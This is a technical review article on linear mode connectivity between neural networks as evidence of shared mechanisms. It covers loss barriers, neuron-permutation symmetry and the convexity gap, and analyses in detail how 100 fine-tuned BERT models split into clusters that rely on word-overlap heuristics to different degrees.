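# Linear connectivity between neural networks as evidence of shared mechanisms

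## Loss barriers, neuron order and what counts as the same mechanism

Two trained neural networks of the same design have linear mode connectivity if averaging their weights, in any proportion, gives a network that performs about as well as they do. Most pairs of separately trained networks lack this property, and their average often does no better than guessing. Around 2022, researchers began to treat the property as evidence about how networks arrive at their answers. Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, found that a region of high loss tended to lie between language models that judged sentence pairs by different rules of thumb. Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, argued that such a region implies that the two networks use different mechanisms. If that is right, a measurement on the weights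 that takes little compute can help show whether two models with equal test scores get them for the same reasons, which the scores alone cannot show.

### The line between two networks

A neural network is a function with many adjustable values, called weights. The loss measures how bad the network's outputs are on a set of examples. Training starts from random weights and lowers the loss in many small steps, each computed from a small random batch of examples. This procedure is called stochastic gradient descent (SGD). Two runs that differ only in their random starting weights, or in the order of the examples, end with different weights but usually almost the same accuracy.

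Write all the weights of a network as one long list θ, and think of the list as a point in a space with millions of dimensions. The loss L(θ) is then a height above that point. Linear interpolation between networks A and B means walking along the straight line that joins them:

θ(α) = (1 − α)θ_A + αθ_B, with α running from 0 to 1.

Each point on the line is a complete network that one can run and score. An ensemble instead runs both networks and averages their outputs. Two good networks nearly always make a good ensemble, but averaging their weights may not produce a good network, because the layers multiply together with nonlinear functions between them.

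The loss barrier is the greatest rise of the loss along the line above the weighted average of the two networks' own losses. In the form that Entezari, Sedghi and colleagues (2021), in *The Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity of Neural Networks*, use, it is

B(θ_A, θ_B) = max over α of { L(θ(α)) − [(1 − α)L(θ_A) + αL(θ_B)] }.

The two networks are linearly connected if the barrier B is close to zero. *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2019) uses an older version that subtracts the mean of the two endpoint values instead. The versions agree when both networks do equally well. But if network A has loss 0.2, network B has loss 0.6, and the loss climbs steadily from one to the other, the first formula gives 0 while the second gives 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, even though the loss has no hump along the line.

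The threshold for treating a barrier as zero is a convention. Frankle and colleagues measured classification error at 30 evenly spaced points and counted any rise under 2% as no barrier. Reporting only the maximum also omits the shape of the curve. Kiss, Muntag and colleagues (2026), in *BUMP*, found that accuracy between suitably matched image classifiers first rises by roughly 0.2 percentage points about a tenth of the way along the line, then drops toward the middle. Juneja and colleagues use a stricter quantity, the convexity gap, defined as the largest barrier on any sub-segment of the line. The barrier also depends on the dataset used to compute the loss, so the loss between the same two networks can stay flat on training data but rise steeply on other data.

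*Landscaping Linear Mode Connectivity* (Singh, Adilova and colleagues, 2024) uses a toy case with a single weight θ to show how a loss barrier can arise. The loss is (θ − 1)²(θ + 1)², so θ = 1 and θ = −1 are both perfect solutions, but halfway between them the loss is 1. The paper also derives an estimate of the barrier that grows with the squared distance between the networks and with the curvature of the loss at the endpoints. The estimate is rough. It gives 4 for the toy case, where the true barrier is 1, though it was in the right range for real image classifiers. Distance and curvature are geometric properties, so any link from them to mechanism needs a separate argument.

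### Curved paths join almost everything

The restriction to straight lines matters because independently trained networks with a clear barrier on the line between them can still be joined by a bent path along which the loss hardly changes. Two groups showed this in 2018. Draxler, Veschgini and colleagues built such paths between random pairs of image classifiers (*Essentially No Barriers in Neural Network Energy Landscape*), and Garipov, Izmailov and colleagues did so for several other architectures (*Loss Surfaces, Mode Connectivity, and Fast Ensembling of DNNs*). This looser property is called mode connectivity, as opposed to linear mode connectivity.

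This result has held up since. Yao, Zhang and Tian (2026), in *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers*, extended it to a diffusion model that generates pictures of flowers and a small model that matches images with captions. Their method moves a few layers at a time toward the other network and retrains after each move to keep the loss low along the path. They note that earlier methods failed on some pairs, so "almost any two" is safer than "any two".

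Curved low-loss paths connect nearly every pair of trained networks, so they cannot distinguish pairs that share mechanisms from pairs that do not. Lubana and colleagues found such paths even between networks that demonstrably relied on different features of the image. Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020), in *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, had already restricted their notion of a basin to straight lines to avoid trivial results of this sort. A basin in this sense is a region of weight space in which trained networks are linearly connected, though a curved low-loss path may still connect two basins.

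### Shared beginnings

Some pairs of networks are linearly connected, and the best-established reason is that they shared part of their training. Frankle and colleagues trained a network for k steps, made two copies, and trained both to the end on differently shuffled and augmented data. With k = 0, the copies start from identical random weights, but they ended up linearly connected only for a small network that classifies handwritten digits. For the larger image classifiers, the error along the line between the copies rose to the level of random guessing. Sharing the first 3% of training was enough to connect the copies of ResNet-20, a small network that sorts photographs into ten classes (the CIFAR-10 dataset). The larger ResNet-50, trained on the much larger ImageNet dataset, needed 20%.

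A late fork also gives the copies less time to drift apart, which alone might have explained the result. Frankle and colleagues therefore reran the experiment on two of the architectures with full-length training after every fork, and the barriers were the same. Singh and colleagues picture the loss as a mountainside with ridges. Copies can descend on opposite sides of a high ridge if they separate near the top, but have at most a small ridge between them if they separate lower down.

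Pretraining a network before fine-tuning copies of it works like a very long shared phase of training. Neyshabur and colleagues fine-tuned an ImageNet classifier twice on new material, such as chest X-rays or clip art, and found no barrier between the two resulting networks. Pairs trained from scratch on the same material did have barriers, even when they started from the same random weights. The fine-tuned pairs also made similar mistakes, and their features in one early layer scored 0.82 on a standard similarity scale from 0 to 1, compared with below 0.01 for pairs trained from scratch.

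This was an early hint that connectivity and shared computation go together, but it is weak evidence of a link between them. A common ancestor would produce similar features, similar mistakes and a flat loss along the line between the networks, whether or not any of these depends on the others. The pattern also has exceptions. Juneja and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, a pretrained language model, many times from one checkpoint and found barriers between some of the resulting models.

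### The same network in a different order

For networks with no shared history, one obstacle to linear connectivity has nothing to do with what they compute. A small network with one input x, two hidden neurons and one output is enough to show it. Each hidden neuron multiplies x by its input weight and applies the ReLU function, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The output is the sum of the two neurons' values, each multiplied by its output weight.

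Network A has input weights (1, −1) and output weights (1, −1), so it computes relu(x) − relu(−x), which equals x for every x. Network B is A with its two neurons swapped. Its input and output weights are both (−1, 1), so it computes −relu(−x) + relu(x), which also equals x. Averaging the two networks' weights makes every weight zero, so the network at the midpoint outputs 0 for every input. If the task is to output x, and the test points are x = 1 and x = −1, the squared loss rises from 0 at A to 1 at the midpoint and falls back to 0 at B. At a fraction α of the way from A to B, the interpolated network outputs (1 − 2α)²x, so a quarter of the way along it outputs x/4 and has a loss of about 0.56.

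Two networks can compute the same function by the same steps and still have a large loss barrier between them. For example, if network B is a copy of network A with its neurons reordered, there can be a large barrier between them. Restoring the original order removes the barrier because the two networks then have identical weights.

The neurons in any hidden layer of a full-sized network can be reordered in the same way. In a layer with weight matrix W and bias b, one can replace W by PW and b by Pb, where P is a matrix that reorders the neurons, and undo the reordering in the next layer by multiplying its weights by the transpose of P. The output does not change because the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately. Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022), in *Git Re-Basin*, count about 10^3498 such reorderings for a modest network with three layers of 512 neurons. Nothing in training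 favors one of them over another. Permutation alignment means searching for the reordering that best matches one network to the other before measuring the barrier.

ReLU networks have a second symmetry. Doubling a neuron's input weights and bias while halving its output weights doesn't change the network's function. Entezari and colleagues set this symmetry aside, reasoning that SGD tends to settle on balanced scales by itself.

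Entezari and colleagues conjectured that, for sufficiently wide networks, the neurons of most SGD solutions can be reordered so that no loss barrier remains between the solutions. Their proof covers only networks with one hidden layer at random initialization. The experimental support came mostly from Ainsworth and colleagues, who obtained the first zero barrier between two independently trained ResNets on CIFAR-10. The networks had to be much wider than usual, because at standard width a barrier remained after reordering. On ImageNet, the best result they reported was a 67% reduction in the barrier.

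Jordan and colleagues (2022) found in *REPAIR* that part of the loss barrier remaining after alignment arises because activity inside the averaged network varies much less from input to input than in either parent. Restoring the normal variation improves the network, although it is then no longer a plain weighted average of its parents. According to Kiss and colleagues, the first demonstration of linear connectivity between transformers, the architecture behind today's language models, came only in 2025 and used a broader class of symmetries than neuron reordering.

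The conjecture is also weaker than the popular image of "one big basin" suggests. *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* (2024) distinguishes a weak statement, that for each pair of networks some reordering connects them, from a strong one, that each network has a single reordering that connects it to all the others. Earlier evidence supported only the weak statement. The restriction to SGD solutions is essential, because Ainsworth and colleagues construct artificial solutions that no reordering can connect.

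Networks can also be linearly connected without alignment. One way is to remove the symmetry from the architecture. *Beyond Structural Symmetries* (2026) describes earlier work that fixed some of each neuron's weights in advance, so that neurons were no longer interchangeable, and obtained linear connectivity with no reordering. The other way is to make the networks even wider. In *Do We Really Need Permutations?*, Ito, Yamada and colleagues (2025) averaged independently trained networks without reordering their neurons. For ResNets at 32 times the standard width, accuracy at the midpoint fell by only 2.7 percentage points, and the loss barrier was 0.09 after they rescaled the outputs to correct the averaged network's confidence. With alignment, the accuracy drop and the loss barrier were both about twice as large in the same setup.

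Their explanation is that in very wide networks, the averaged network's outputs are nearly proportional to the sum of its two parents' outputs, so it behaves like an ensemble of them. The members of an ensemble don't need to work alike, and the ensemble may even benefit when they don't, so a low barrier between two such networks can arise without shared mechanisms. The experiments covered only small image datasets, and production models may not be wide enough, in the relevant sense, for the effect to carry over.

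### Two cues and a flat line

A second toy example shows the opposite failure, in which the barrier is zero but the networks use different mechanisms. The model takes two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. The label y is 1 or −1, and both inputs always equal y in the training data. For example, x₁ could represent the shape of an animal and x₂ the background of the photograph, in a collection where every cow stands on grass. The background is a spurious cue because it predicts the label in the training data but not in general.

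Network A has weights (1, 0) and uses only the shape, while network B has weights (0, 1) and uses only the background. Both are perfect on the training data. The interpolated network has weights (1 − α, α) and outputs (1 − α)y + αy = y, so the loss is zero along the whole line. If we flip the second cue so that x₂ = −y, A still outputs y, B outputs −y and is wrong every time, and the network at the midpoint outputs 0.

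Measuring the barrier on the flipped data doesn't reveal the difference either. The squared loss there is 4α², which rises from 0 for A to 4 for B and never exceeds the weighted average of the two endpoint losses, so the barrier is zero on this dataset too. The endpoint losses themselves, 0 and 4, do show the difference, and measuring them requires no interpolation.

A reader could object that the example is too easy. With a linear model and squared loss, the loss is convex in the weights, so no pair of models has a barrier on any data. The loss of a deep network is not convex in the weights, and work by Juneja, Lubana and their colleagues suggests that deep networks that rely on different cues often do have a barrier between them. But this is a finding about particular architectures and training procedures, and it doesn't follow from the definition.

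### Four things "the same" could mean

Whether two networks share a mechanism depends on what one asks of them, and the literature uses at least four standards.

The most lenient standard requires the same predictions on familiar data, that is, new examples of the kind the networks trained on. Equal accuracy does not guarantee this. Two classifiers that are each right 90% of the time can disagree on 20% of the examples if their mistakes never coincide. Yunis (2026), in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, reports experiments from 2022 in which many copies of a network, trained separately after a shared phase, could be mixed in any proportion with no loss of quality. On tasks where training accuracy stayed below 100%, all the copies together classified markedly fewer examples correctly than a typical copy did alone, counting only the examples that every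 copy got right. Yunis concludes that the copies are not similar functions. This measure somewhat exaggerates their differences, because adding copies can only shrink the set of examples that all of them get right, but it does show that networks connected by a flat line can disagree on some examples, even in the training set.

A stricter standard requires two networks to behave the same way on shifted data, where the usual regularities no longer hold. Researchers build diagnostic test sets to check this, and the rule a network follows on them is its generalization strategy. The two-cue models meet the first standard but fail this one when the background flips.

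Lubana and colleagues call two networks mechanistically similar if the same set of changes to the input leaves the performance of both intact. By this definition, a network that ignores backgrounds is not similar to one that ignores shapes, but two networks that ignore backgrounds and need shapes may be similar even if they use shape quite differently.

The most demanding standard requires both networks to use the same algorithm internally. Two programs can sort every list correctly, one by repeatedly swapping neighbours and the other by merging sorted halves, and no comparison of their inputs and outputs will tell them apart. Applying this standard to neural networks requires knowing their intermediate steps, which is possible for few networks so far. The two swapped ReLU networks meet this standard as well as the other three.

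### Two claims that are easy to confuse

The necessity claim is that two networks with the same mechanism always have a low barrier between them, once symmetries are accounted for. It neither implies nor follows from the sufficiency claim, which is that two networks with a low barrier between them always have the same mechanism.

Lubana and colleagues argue that if two networks lack linear connectivity, up to the symmetries of the architecture, their mechanisms must differ. This is the contrapositive of the claim that linear connectivity is necessary for a shared mechanism. Both versions rule out only a pair with the same mechanism and a barrier between them. The thesis doesn't cover pairs without a barrier, so it doesn't imply that linearly connected networks share a mechanism.

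The necessity claim is false without the clause about symmetries, because the swapped ReLU networks in the toy example differ only in neuron order and still have a barrier between them. The two-cue example shows that the sufficiency claim is also false as a statement about all models. How far each claim holds for deep networks trained in ordinary ways remains open.

The sufficiency claim is easier to refute than the necessity claim. A connected pair that behaves differently on some diagnostic set would refute it, and both the connectivity and the behavior can be measured. Refuting the necessity claim requires a pair with a known common mechanism and a barrier that no symmetry can remove, and it is very hard to establish that no symmetry can remove a barrier. Ainsworth and colleagues point out that a failed search never shows that no good reordering of the neurons exists, because there are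 so many possible reorderings. They offer two explanations for the barriers that remained between networks of standard width, that the search had failed or that some other symmetry was at work. A defender of the necessity claim could add a third, that those networks computed differently.

The size of a barrier also depends on factors with no evident connection to mechanism, such as depth. On handwritten digits, before any alignment, Entezari and colleagues measured an average barrier of 0.02 between networks with one hidden layer and 0.90 between much deeper ones. Both kinds of network classified at least 98% of the test digits correctly. Barriers should therefore be compared only between pairs of networks with the same architecture, width and data.

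A stricter standard for "same mechanism" makes the necessity claim less demanding and the sufficiency claim more so. If the standard is the same internal algorithm, the necessity claim applies to few pairs of networks and has a fair chance of being true, while the sufficiency claim is very demanding. If the standard is only the same predictions on familiar data, the sufficiency claim is modest, but the necessity claim applies to far more pairs.

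## BERT models that judge entailment by different rules

The best-known evidence that loss barriers correspond to differences in strategy comes from 100 copies of the language model BERT. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned the copies on the same dataset to test whether they would all handle grammar the same way. The copies did almost equally well on new examples of the familiar kind, but their accuracy ranged from 5% to 55% on sentences designed to expose a particular shortcut. In 2022, Juneja and colleagues took the same 100 models and tested whether the loss on the lines between them, measured on ordinary examples, would separate those that used the shortcut from those that used it less.

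### Entailment and its shortcuts

The models perform natural language inference. A model reads two sentences, the premise and the hypothesis, and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, meaning that the hypothesis must be true if the premise is. For example, "Finally she turned back to him" entails "She turned to him". The training examples came from the Multi-Genre Natural Language Inference corpus (MNLI), which labels each pair as entailment, contradiction or neutral. "You outwitted me" and "You have never outwitted me" are a contradiction. A pair is neutral if the premise doesn't determine whether the hypothesis is true, as with a premise that someone lives in Carrollton and a hypothesis that they have a house there.

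A model can get many such pairs right without working out what either sentence means. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) describes three shortcuts, or heuristics, and introduces a test set, HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems), to detect them. Each heuristic is a rule for when to answer "entailment" that gives the wrong answer on some simple sentences.

| Heuristic | Answer "entailment" if the hypothesis is | Premise | Hypothesis (not entailed) |
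|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | made only of words from the premise | The doctor was paid by the actor. | The doctor paid the actor. |
| Subsequence | an unbroken run of words from the premise | The doctor near the actor danced. | The actor danced. |
| Constituent | a complete phrase or clause of the premise | If the artist slept, the actor ran. | The artist slept. |

The heuristics are nested, since a complete clause is also an unbroken run of words from the premise, and any such run is also a selection of words from the premise. So a model that strictly followed the lexical overlap heuristic would fail all three examples in the table. McCoy and colleagues kept the tests separate by making sure that no lexical overlap example also fit a narrower heuristic.

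HANS contains 30,000 sentence pairs generated from templates, 10,000 for each heuristic. The heuristic gives the right answer for half of the pairs and the wrong answer for the other half. HANS merges contradiction and neutral into a single label, non-entailment, so guessing scores 50%. A model that always applied the heuristic would score 100% on the first half and 0% on the second. The second half is the informative one, so the HANS accuracies below are for that half unless labeled as accuracies on entailed pairs.

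The MNLI training set barely penalizes these shortcuts. McCoy and colleagues counted 2,158 training pairs that support the lexical overlap heuristic and 261 that contradict it, so the heuristic is right 89% of the time when it applies. About half of the exceptions have a negation in the premise but not in the hypothesis, such as the premise "I don't care" with the hypothesis "I care". A model can get those right by learning a second shortcut about negation. Word overlap is therefore a spurious cue, and a model that relies on it has almost the same training loss as one that tracks who did what to whom.

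More recent work confirms that BERT actually uses such cues. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, had a language model edit sentence pairs to remove a surface pattern while preserving the relation between the sentences. They then checked whether the classifier's probability for the associated label fell. For BERT trained on MNLI, 9 of the 10 patterns passed this test, and the method recovered the known biases toward word overlap and negation. Larger models can do much better on HANS when the prompt includes worked examples. Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues (2024), in *Lost in Inference*, found that the base versions of Llama 3.1 and Mistral did poorly without examples and far better with a few. BERT's failures on HANS are therefore evidence about small models fine-tuned on MNLI, the kind used in the experiment on loss barriers.

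### A hundred runs from one starting point

All 100 models began from the same pretrained weights. McCoy and colleagues added a linear classifier on top of each and trained the whole network on MNLI for three passes through the data. The runs differed only in the random seed, which set the classifier's initial weights and the order of the training examples.

On MNLI's validation set, which contains new examples of the same kind, every model scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. On average, two models gave the same label to 93.1% of the examples. Of the 9,815 examples, all 100 models got 6,526 right and all 100 got 526 wrong.

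On HANS, accuracy varied most on the lexical overlap pairs, where it ranged from 5% to 55%, with a mean of 28%. It ranged from 3% to 24% on the constituent pairs and from 1% to 14% on the subsequence pairs. Juneja and colleagues therefore used lexical overlap accuracy as their main measure of strategy. They call the low scorers heuristic models and the high scorers generalizing models, although even the best generalizing models scored only slightly above chance.

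McCoy and colleagues suspected that the loss surface has many local minima equally attractive to training, so which one a model reaches is nearly arbitrary. Juneja and colleagues examined the surface directly by measuring the MNLI loss along straight lines between models, starting with the five best and five worst on lexical overlap. The loss stayed low between two good models and between two bad ones, but tended to rise between a good model and a bad one.

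The bad models appeared to share a region of weight space, since the loss between them was low. If a barrier were simply the result of a failed training run, with each bad model in its own region, there would have been barriers between the bad models as well.

Neuron order probably doesn't explain the barriers either. Juneja and colleagues applied the alignment methods of Ainsworth and colleagues to neurons within the models' attention heads, the units that let a transformer combine information from different words. The methods didn't move any neurons. That is expected for models that started from the same pretrained model, though the methods could have missed a better order.

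In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) later found barriers between fine-tuned copies of BERT on other language tasks. They trained each pair of copies on the same data in the same order, but slightly perturbed the weights of one copy during fine-tuning. Earlier perturbations produced larger barriers. More pretraining did not always reduce the barriers, and on two entailment-style tasks the most heavily pretrained version of BERT had the largest ones. They also found that longer pretraining could make fine-tuning on mathematics problems less stable in OLMo, a newer language model. These experiments are further evidence that the barriers exist, but they don't test whether the barriers are linked to rules such as lexical overlap.

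### Humps that the barrier misses

To sort all 100 models, Juneja and colleagues needed a number for each pair. The loss barrier, the obvious choice, can be zero even when the loss has a large hump along the line between two models, because the hump can start from points where the loss is lower than at the ends.

Suppose the loss on the line between two networks is 0.5 at both ends and in the middle, but 0.2 at the one-quarter and three-quarter points. The loss never rises above 0.5, so the barrier over the whole line is 0. But between the two low points, the loss rises from 0.2 to 0.5 and falls back to 0.2, so that stretch has a barrier of 0.3. The line crosses two valleys, and each network is on the outer slope of its own valley.

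The convexity gap picks up this hump because it is the largest barrier on any sub-segment of the line:

CG(θ_A, θ_B) = max over β and γ between 0 and 1 of B(θ(β), θ(γ)).

In the example, no other sub-segment has a barrier above 0.3, so the gap is 0.3. The gap cannot be smaller than the ordinary barrier, because the whole line counts as one of its sub-segments. A gap of zero means the loss is convex along the line, with no hump anywhere.

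Lines like the one in the example can occur in practice because training doesn't stop where the loss on new examples is lowest. When Juneja and colleagues interpolated between two generalizing models, the MNLI validation loss fell below its value at either end. If two models lie in different valleys and the loss at first falls on the way from each to the other, the barrier understates the height of the ridge between them.

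The convexity gap goes with a stricter idea of a basin. Juneja and colleagues define an ε-convex basin as a convex set of weights in which averaging never costs more than ε. For any networks w₁, …, w_n in the set, and any non-negative proportions α₁, …, α_n that add up to 1,

L(α₁w₁ + … + α_n w_n) ≤ ε + α₁L(w₁) + … + α_n L(w_n).

Two networks in such a basin have a convexity gap of at most ε. By the inequality with n = 2, the barrier between any two points of the basin is at most ε. The basin is convex, so it contains the whole line segment between the two networks, and the same bound applies to every sub-segment.

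Small gaps between pairs of networks don't guarantee that a mixture of three or more will work. Juneja and colleagues plotted the loss on flat planes through three models at a time and found a region of higher loss in the middle, even when all three models came from the same group. This region was smallest for three generalizing models. On planes that mixed the two kinds of model, it was larger and crossed the edge between models of different kinds.

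Under this definition, the two networks in the example belong to different basins for any ε below 0.3, even though the barrier between them is zero. Networks that are split by the convexity gap can therefore still be linearly mode connected under the ordinary barrier definition.

### From 4,950 lines to two clusters

One hundred models make 4,950 pairs. For each pair, Juneja and colleagues took 11 evenly spaced points on the line between the two models, including both ends, and measured the loss at each point on the same random sample of 512 MNLI validation examples. They computed the convexity gap from those 11 losses. Computing all the gaps took 114 hours on GPUs.

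With 11 points, the shortest sub-segment that can show a hump spans a fifth of the line, so the method would miss a narrow hump. Sampling noise tends to inflate the result instead, because the method takes the largest of many noisy barriers. Using the same 512 examples for the whole line limits this inflation. When Juneja and colleagues repeated the measurement with 256 examples, no model changed cluster.

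They grouped the models by spectral clustering. This method treats the models as points in a network, where a smaller gap between two models means a stronger link. It then finds coordinates that place strongly linked models close together and divides the points into groups. It doesn't use HANS scores. However, spectral clustering returns as many groups as the user requests, so its output alone isn't evidence that there are two basins. The table of gaps is better evidence. When the models are sorted by lexical overlap accuracy, the table shows visible blocks of models with small gaps among themselves and large gaps to the rest.

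Each model also gets a continuous score, its distance from the center of one cluster minus its distance from the center of the other. The correlation between this score and lexical overlap accuracy was −0.65 with 256 examples and stronger with 512. The sign depends only on which distance is subtracted from the other. Models in the larger cluster that lay close to the border behaved a little more like heuristic models than the rest of that cluster did.

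The same procedure did worse with barrier height in place of the convexity gap, giving a correlation of −0.49. Juneja and colleagues also tried the area under the loss curve, after shifting the curve so that its lowest point was zero, and the blocks in the table became much less crisp. This may be because the area can be the same whether a line has one valley or two. Joining the five points of the earlier two-valley line with straight segments gives an area of 0.15. A line that falls steadily from 0.5 to 0.2 in the middle and rises back to 0.5 has the same area, but its convexity gap is 0, compared with 0.3 for the two-valley line.

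The convexity gap predicted HANS accuracy better than the two other summaries of the loss curve, so the strongest link to HANS accuracy is not with the loss barrier as usually defined. Among the simpler measures, Euclidean distance between the models' weights predicted HANS accuracy well, but the sharpness of each model's minimum predicted it poorly.

### What the clusters have in common, and what they don't

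The smaller cluster contains 12 models and the larger one 88. Mean accuracy on MNLI was 0.839 in the smaller cluster and 0.844 in the larger, a difference of about 49 examples out of 9,815. Mean accuracy on the lexical overlap pairs was 0.096 in the smaller cluster and 0.301 in the larger. The best of the 12 models scored about 0.16 on these pairs, well below the larger cluster's mean.

The models behave very differently, even though a standard test would not distinguish them. Clustering on the MNLI loss alone picked out 12 models that all follow the lexical overlap heuristic almost always.

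Accuracy on the lexical overlap pairs varies much more in the larger cluster, with a standard deviation of 0.110 against 0.033 in the smaller one. These figures imply that cluster membership accounts for only about 30% of the variance in lexical overlap accuracy across all 100 models. Most of the rest lies among the 88 models in the larger cluster. This counts against the sufficiency claim, because models grouped together for their small gaps still differ widely in how often they fall for the heuristic. It doesn't clearly refute the claim, since clustering doesn't guarantee that the gap between every two members is close to zero.

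Separate evidence indicates that the two kinds of model differ internally. In *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity*, Brown, Godfrey and colleagues (2023) built hybrids from the ten best and ten worst of the same BERT models on lexical overlap. Each hybrid connected the first layers of one model directly to the remaining layers of another. If the switch came early, the hybrid did almost as well on MNLI as the two original models, whichever models it combined. If the switch came after more than three quarters of the layers, hybrids of a good and a bad model lost a good deal of accuracy, while hybrids of two good or two bad models lost almost none.

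So the models seem to process sentences in compatible ways through most of their layers and to diverge near the end. The experiment used neither interpolation nor the clusters, so it is a useful independent check on the split in behavior. It also suggests that neuron order isn't the problem, at least in the shared early layers. If the neurons there had been in different orders, plugging one model's layers directly into another would have failed. But Brown and colleagues compared only the extremes. They describe sorting the models by HANS accuracy as essentially equivalent to sorting by connectivity, which is too strong given the wide spread inside the larger cluster.

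### Syntax and bags of words

Juneja and colleagues call the larger cluster syntax-aware and compare the smaller one to a bag-of-words model, which uses the words in a sentence but ignores their order. They base this description partly on the lexical overlap scores and partly on the constituent pairs, where the pattern reversed. Models with high accuracy on those pairs tended to be in the smaller cluster, while models in the larger cluster tended to wrongly apply the constituent heuristic.

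Juneja and colleagues conjecture that models which avoid the constituent heuristic, like those in the smaller cluster, do so because they have failed to learn syntax. To infer "the artist slept" from "If the artist slept, the actor ran" by this heuristic, a model has to recognize that "the artist slept" is a complete clause, which it can't do without some grasp of sentence structure. Across the 100 models, those with higher accuracy on the constituent pairs also tended to have lower accuracy on MNLI and on most of the other diagnostic sets.

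The interpretation is plausible, but the heuristics are nested, so a model that answered "entailment" whenever the premise contained all the words of the hypothesis would fail on the constituent pairs too. Models in the smaller cluster do slightly better on those pairs, so they can't be following the lexical overlap heuristic strictly. Perhaps they compare the two sets of words as a whole. "The doctor was paid by the actor" and "The doctor paid the actor" share nearly all their words, while most of "If the artist slept, the actor ran" is missing from "The artist slept". A model that ignored word order could still be less confident about the second pair. This guess would fit the bag-of-words label better than the strict heuristic does.

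The clusters might also differ in whether they use word order at all, with syntax playing no special role. Juneja and colleagues reject this alternative because the clusters predict accuracy on the subsequence pairs poorly. Applying the subsequence heuristic requires word order but no parsing, so clusters that differed in their use of word order should have predicted this accuracy well. But accuracy on these pairs varied little, which weakens the argument. Its standard deviation across the 100 models was only 2 percentage points, compared with 12 for lexical overlap, so the clusters had little variation to predict. The models that did badly on these pairs also still tended to be in the smaller cluster.

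HANS scores partly reflect how readily a model answers "entailment" in general. For each heuristic, models that did better on the non-entailed pairs, where the heuristic fails, did worse on the entailed pairs, where it works. For lexical overlap, though, the better models must also have been distinguishing some of the non-entailed pairs from the entailed ones. A model that couldn't tell them apart would lose as much accuracy on one kind as it gained on the other, but accuracy on the entailed pairs stayed between 93% and 98% in all 100 models, while accuracy on the non-entailed pairs ranged over 50 points.

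Models in the syntax-aware cluster averaged 30%, well below the 50% that guessing would give, so a typical one still follows the heuristic on most of the pairs designed to expose it. This is clearest with passive sentences, where all 100 models answered "entailment" to almost any premise whose words reappeared in the hypothesis, regardless of who did what. Every model correctly accepted nearly all pairs like "The authors were supported by the tourists" and "The tourists supported the authors". But no model got more than 4% right when the hypothesis reversed the roles, as in "The senators were helped by the managers" and "The senators helped the managers".

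McCoy and colleagues point to earlier work in which the same pretrained BERT did well at matching verbs to their subjects, which requires telling subjects from objects. They conclude that much of the failure comes from MNLI, which gives a model too little signal to use the grammatical information it already has. On this reading, neither cluster learned the task as a person would understand it. Fine-tuning instead produced two mixtures of shortcuts that work almost equally well on MNLI, one of which makes more use of sentence structure than the other.

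### Constant loss, changing behavior

A curved path of low loss can still connect a heuristic model to a generalizing one, as it can almost any two trained networks. Juneja and colleagues easily found such paths with the method of Garipov and colleagues, which bends a line between two networks and trains the points along it to have low loss. In the example they plot, about 720 training steps produced a path along which the MNLI loss is nearly constant.

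Along the curved paths, performance on the lexical overlap pairs got worse and the HANS loss peaked, with no corresponding peak in the MNLI loss. On the straight lines between the two kinds of model, only the MNLI loss had such a peak. A path can therefore pass through networks that are equally good on MNLI but rely on word overlap to very different degrees.

Behavior also changes along straight lines that stay within one cluster. On the line between two heuristic models, the HANS loss was markedly lower in the interior than at the ends, so their basin contains networks that do better on this measure than the ones SGD found. Accuracy did not improve as consistently. Loss penalizes confident mistakes more than less confident ones, so the averaged networks may often have given the same wrong answers with less confidence.

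Based on the curved paths, Juneja and colleagues suggest that many networks in the region of constant MNLI loss around the generalizing models rely on word overlap. Yet 88 of the 100 ordinary fine-tuning runs ended up in the cluster that relies less on word overlap.

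## Rival explanations of the BERT clusters, and settings where they fade

The 12 BERT models in the smaller cluster rely on word overlap more than the other 88, but they also score slightly lower on MNLI, and their weights lie some distance from those of the larger cluster. Either difference could explain the humps in the loss between the clusters, and so could a difference in the shape of the minima, if there is one. The match between cluster and strategy would then be a by-product.

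### Sharp minima

Two findings by Juneja and colleagues count against sharpness as an explanation of the clusters. A minimum is sharp if small changes to the weights raise the loss steeply. If heuristic models were in sharp minima and generalizing models in wide ones, the line between them might cross high loss only because the loss rises steeply near the heuristic model. But Juneja and colleagues found low loss between pairs of heuristic models. They also measured sharpness directly, as the largest rise in MNLI loss they could find within a tiny box around each model's weights, and it was a much worse predictor of lexical overlap accuracy than cluster membership was.

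Rescaling a ReLU neuron's weights can change this kind of sharpness without changing the network's function. *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2023) avoids this problem by scaling the allowed change in each weight by the weight's own size. It applied this measure to 50 of the same 100 BERT models, picked at random. The measure's rank correlation with the error rate never exceeded 0.04 on MNLI or on any of the three HANS subsets, where 0 means no relation and 1 means an identical ranking. The models' error rates varied widely on the lexical overlap pairs, so the low correlation there wasn't due to a lack of variation, and sharpness doesn't explain the clusters.

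### Better models or different ones

Model quality is harder to rule out as an explanation. Some fine-tuning runs may turn out worse than others, and the worse models may both end up apart from the rest and do worse on difficult tests. Juneja and colleagues repeated their clustering on two more tasks, and those results help show whether the clusters follow quality or strategy.

The first task is Quora Question Pairs (QQP), a set of 400,000 pairs of questions labeled as duplicates or not. Its diagnostic set, PAWS-QQP, contains questions with their words rearranged, often in ways that change the meaning, so a model that relies on word overlap will make mistakes. The second task is the Corpus of Linguistic Acceptability (CoLA), which asks whether a sentence is grammatical. For example, "Betsy buttered the toast" is acceptable, but "Betsy buttered at the toast" is not. The sentences in CoLA's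 diagnostic set come from different linguistics papers than those in its training set.

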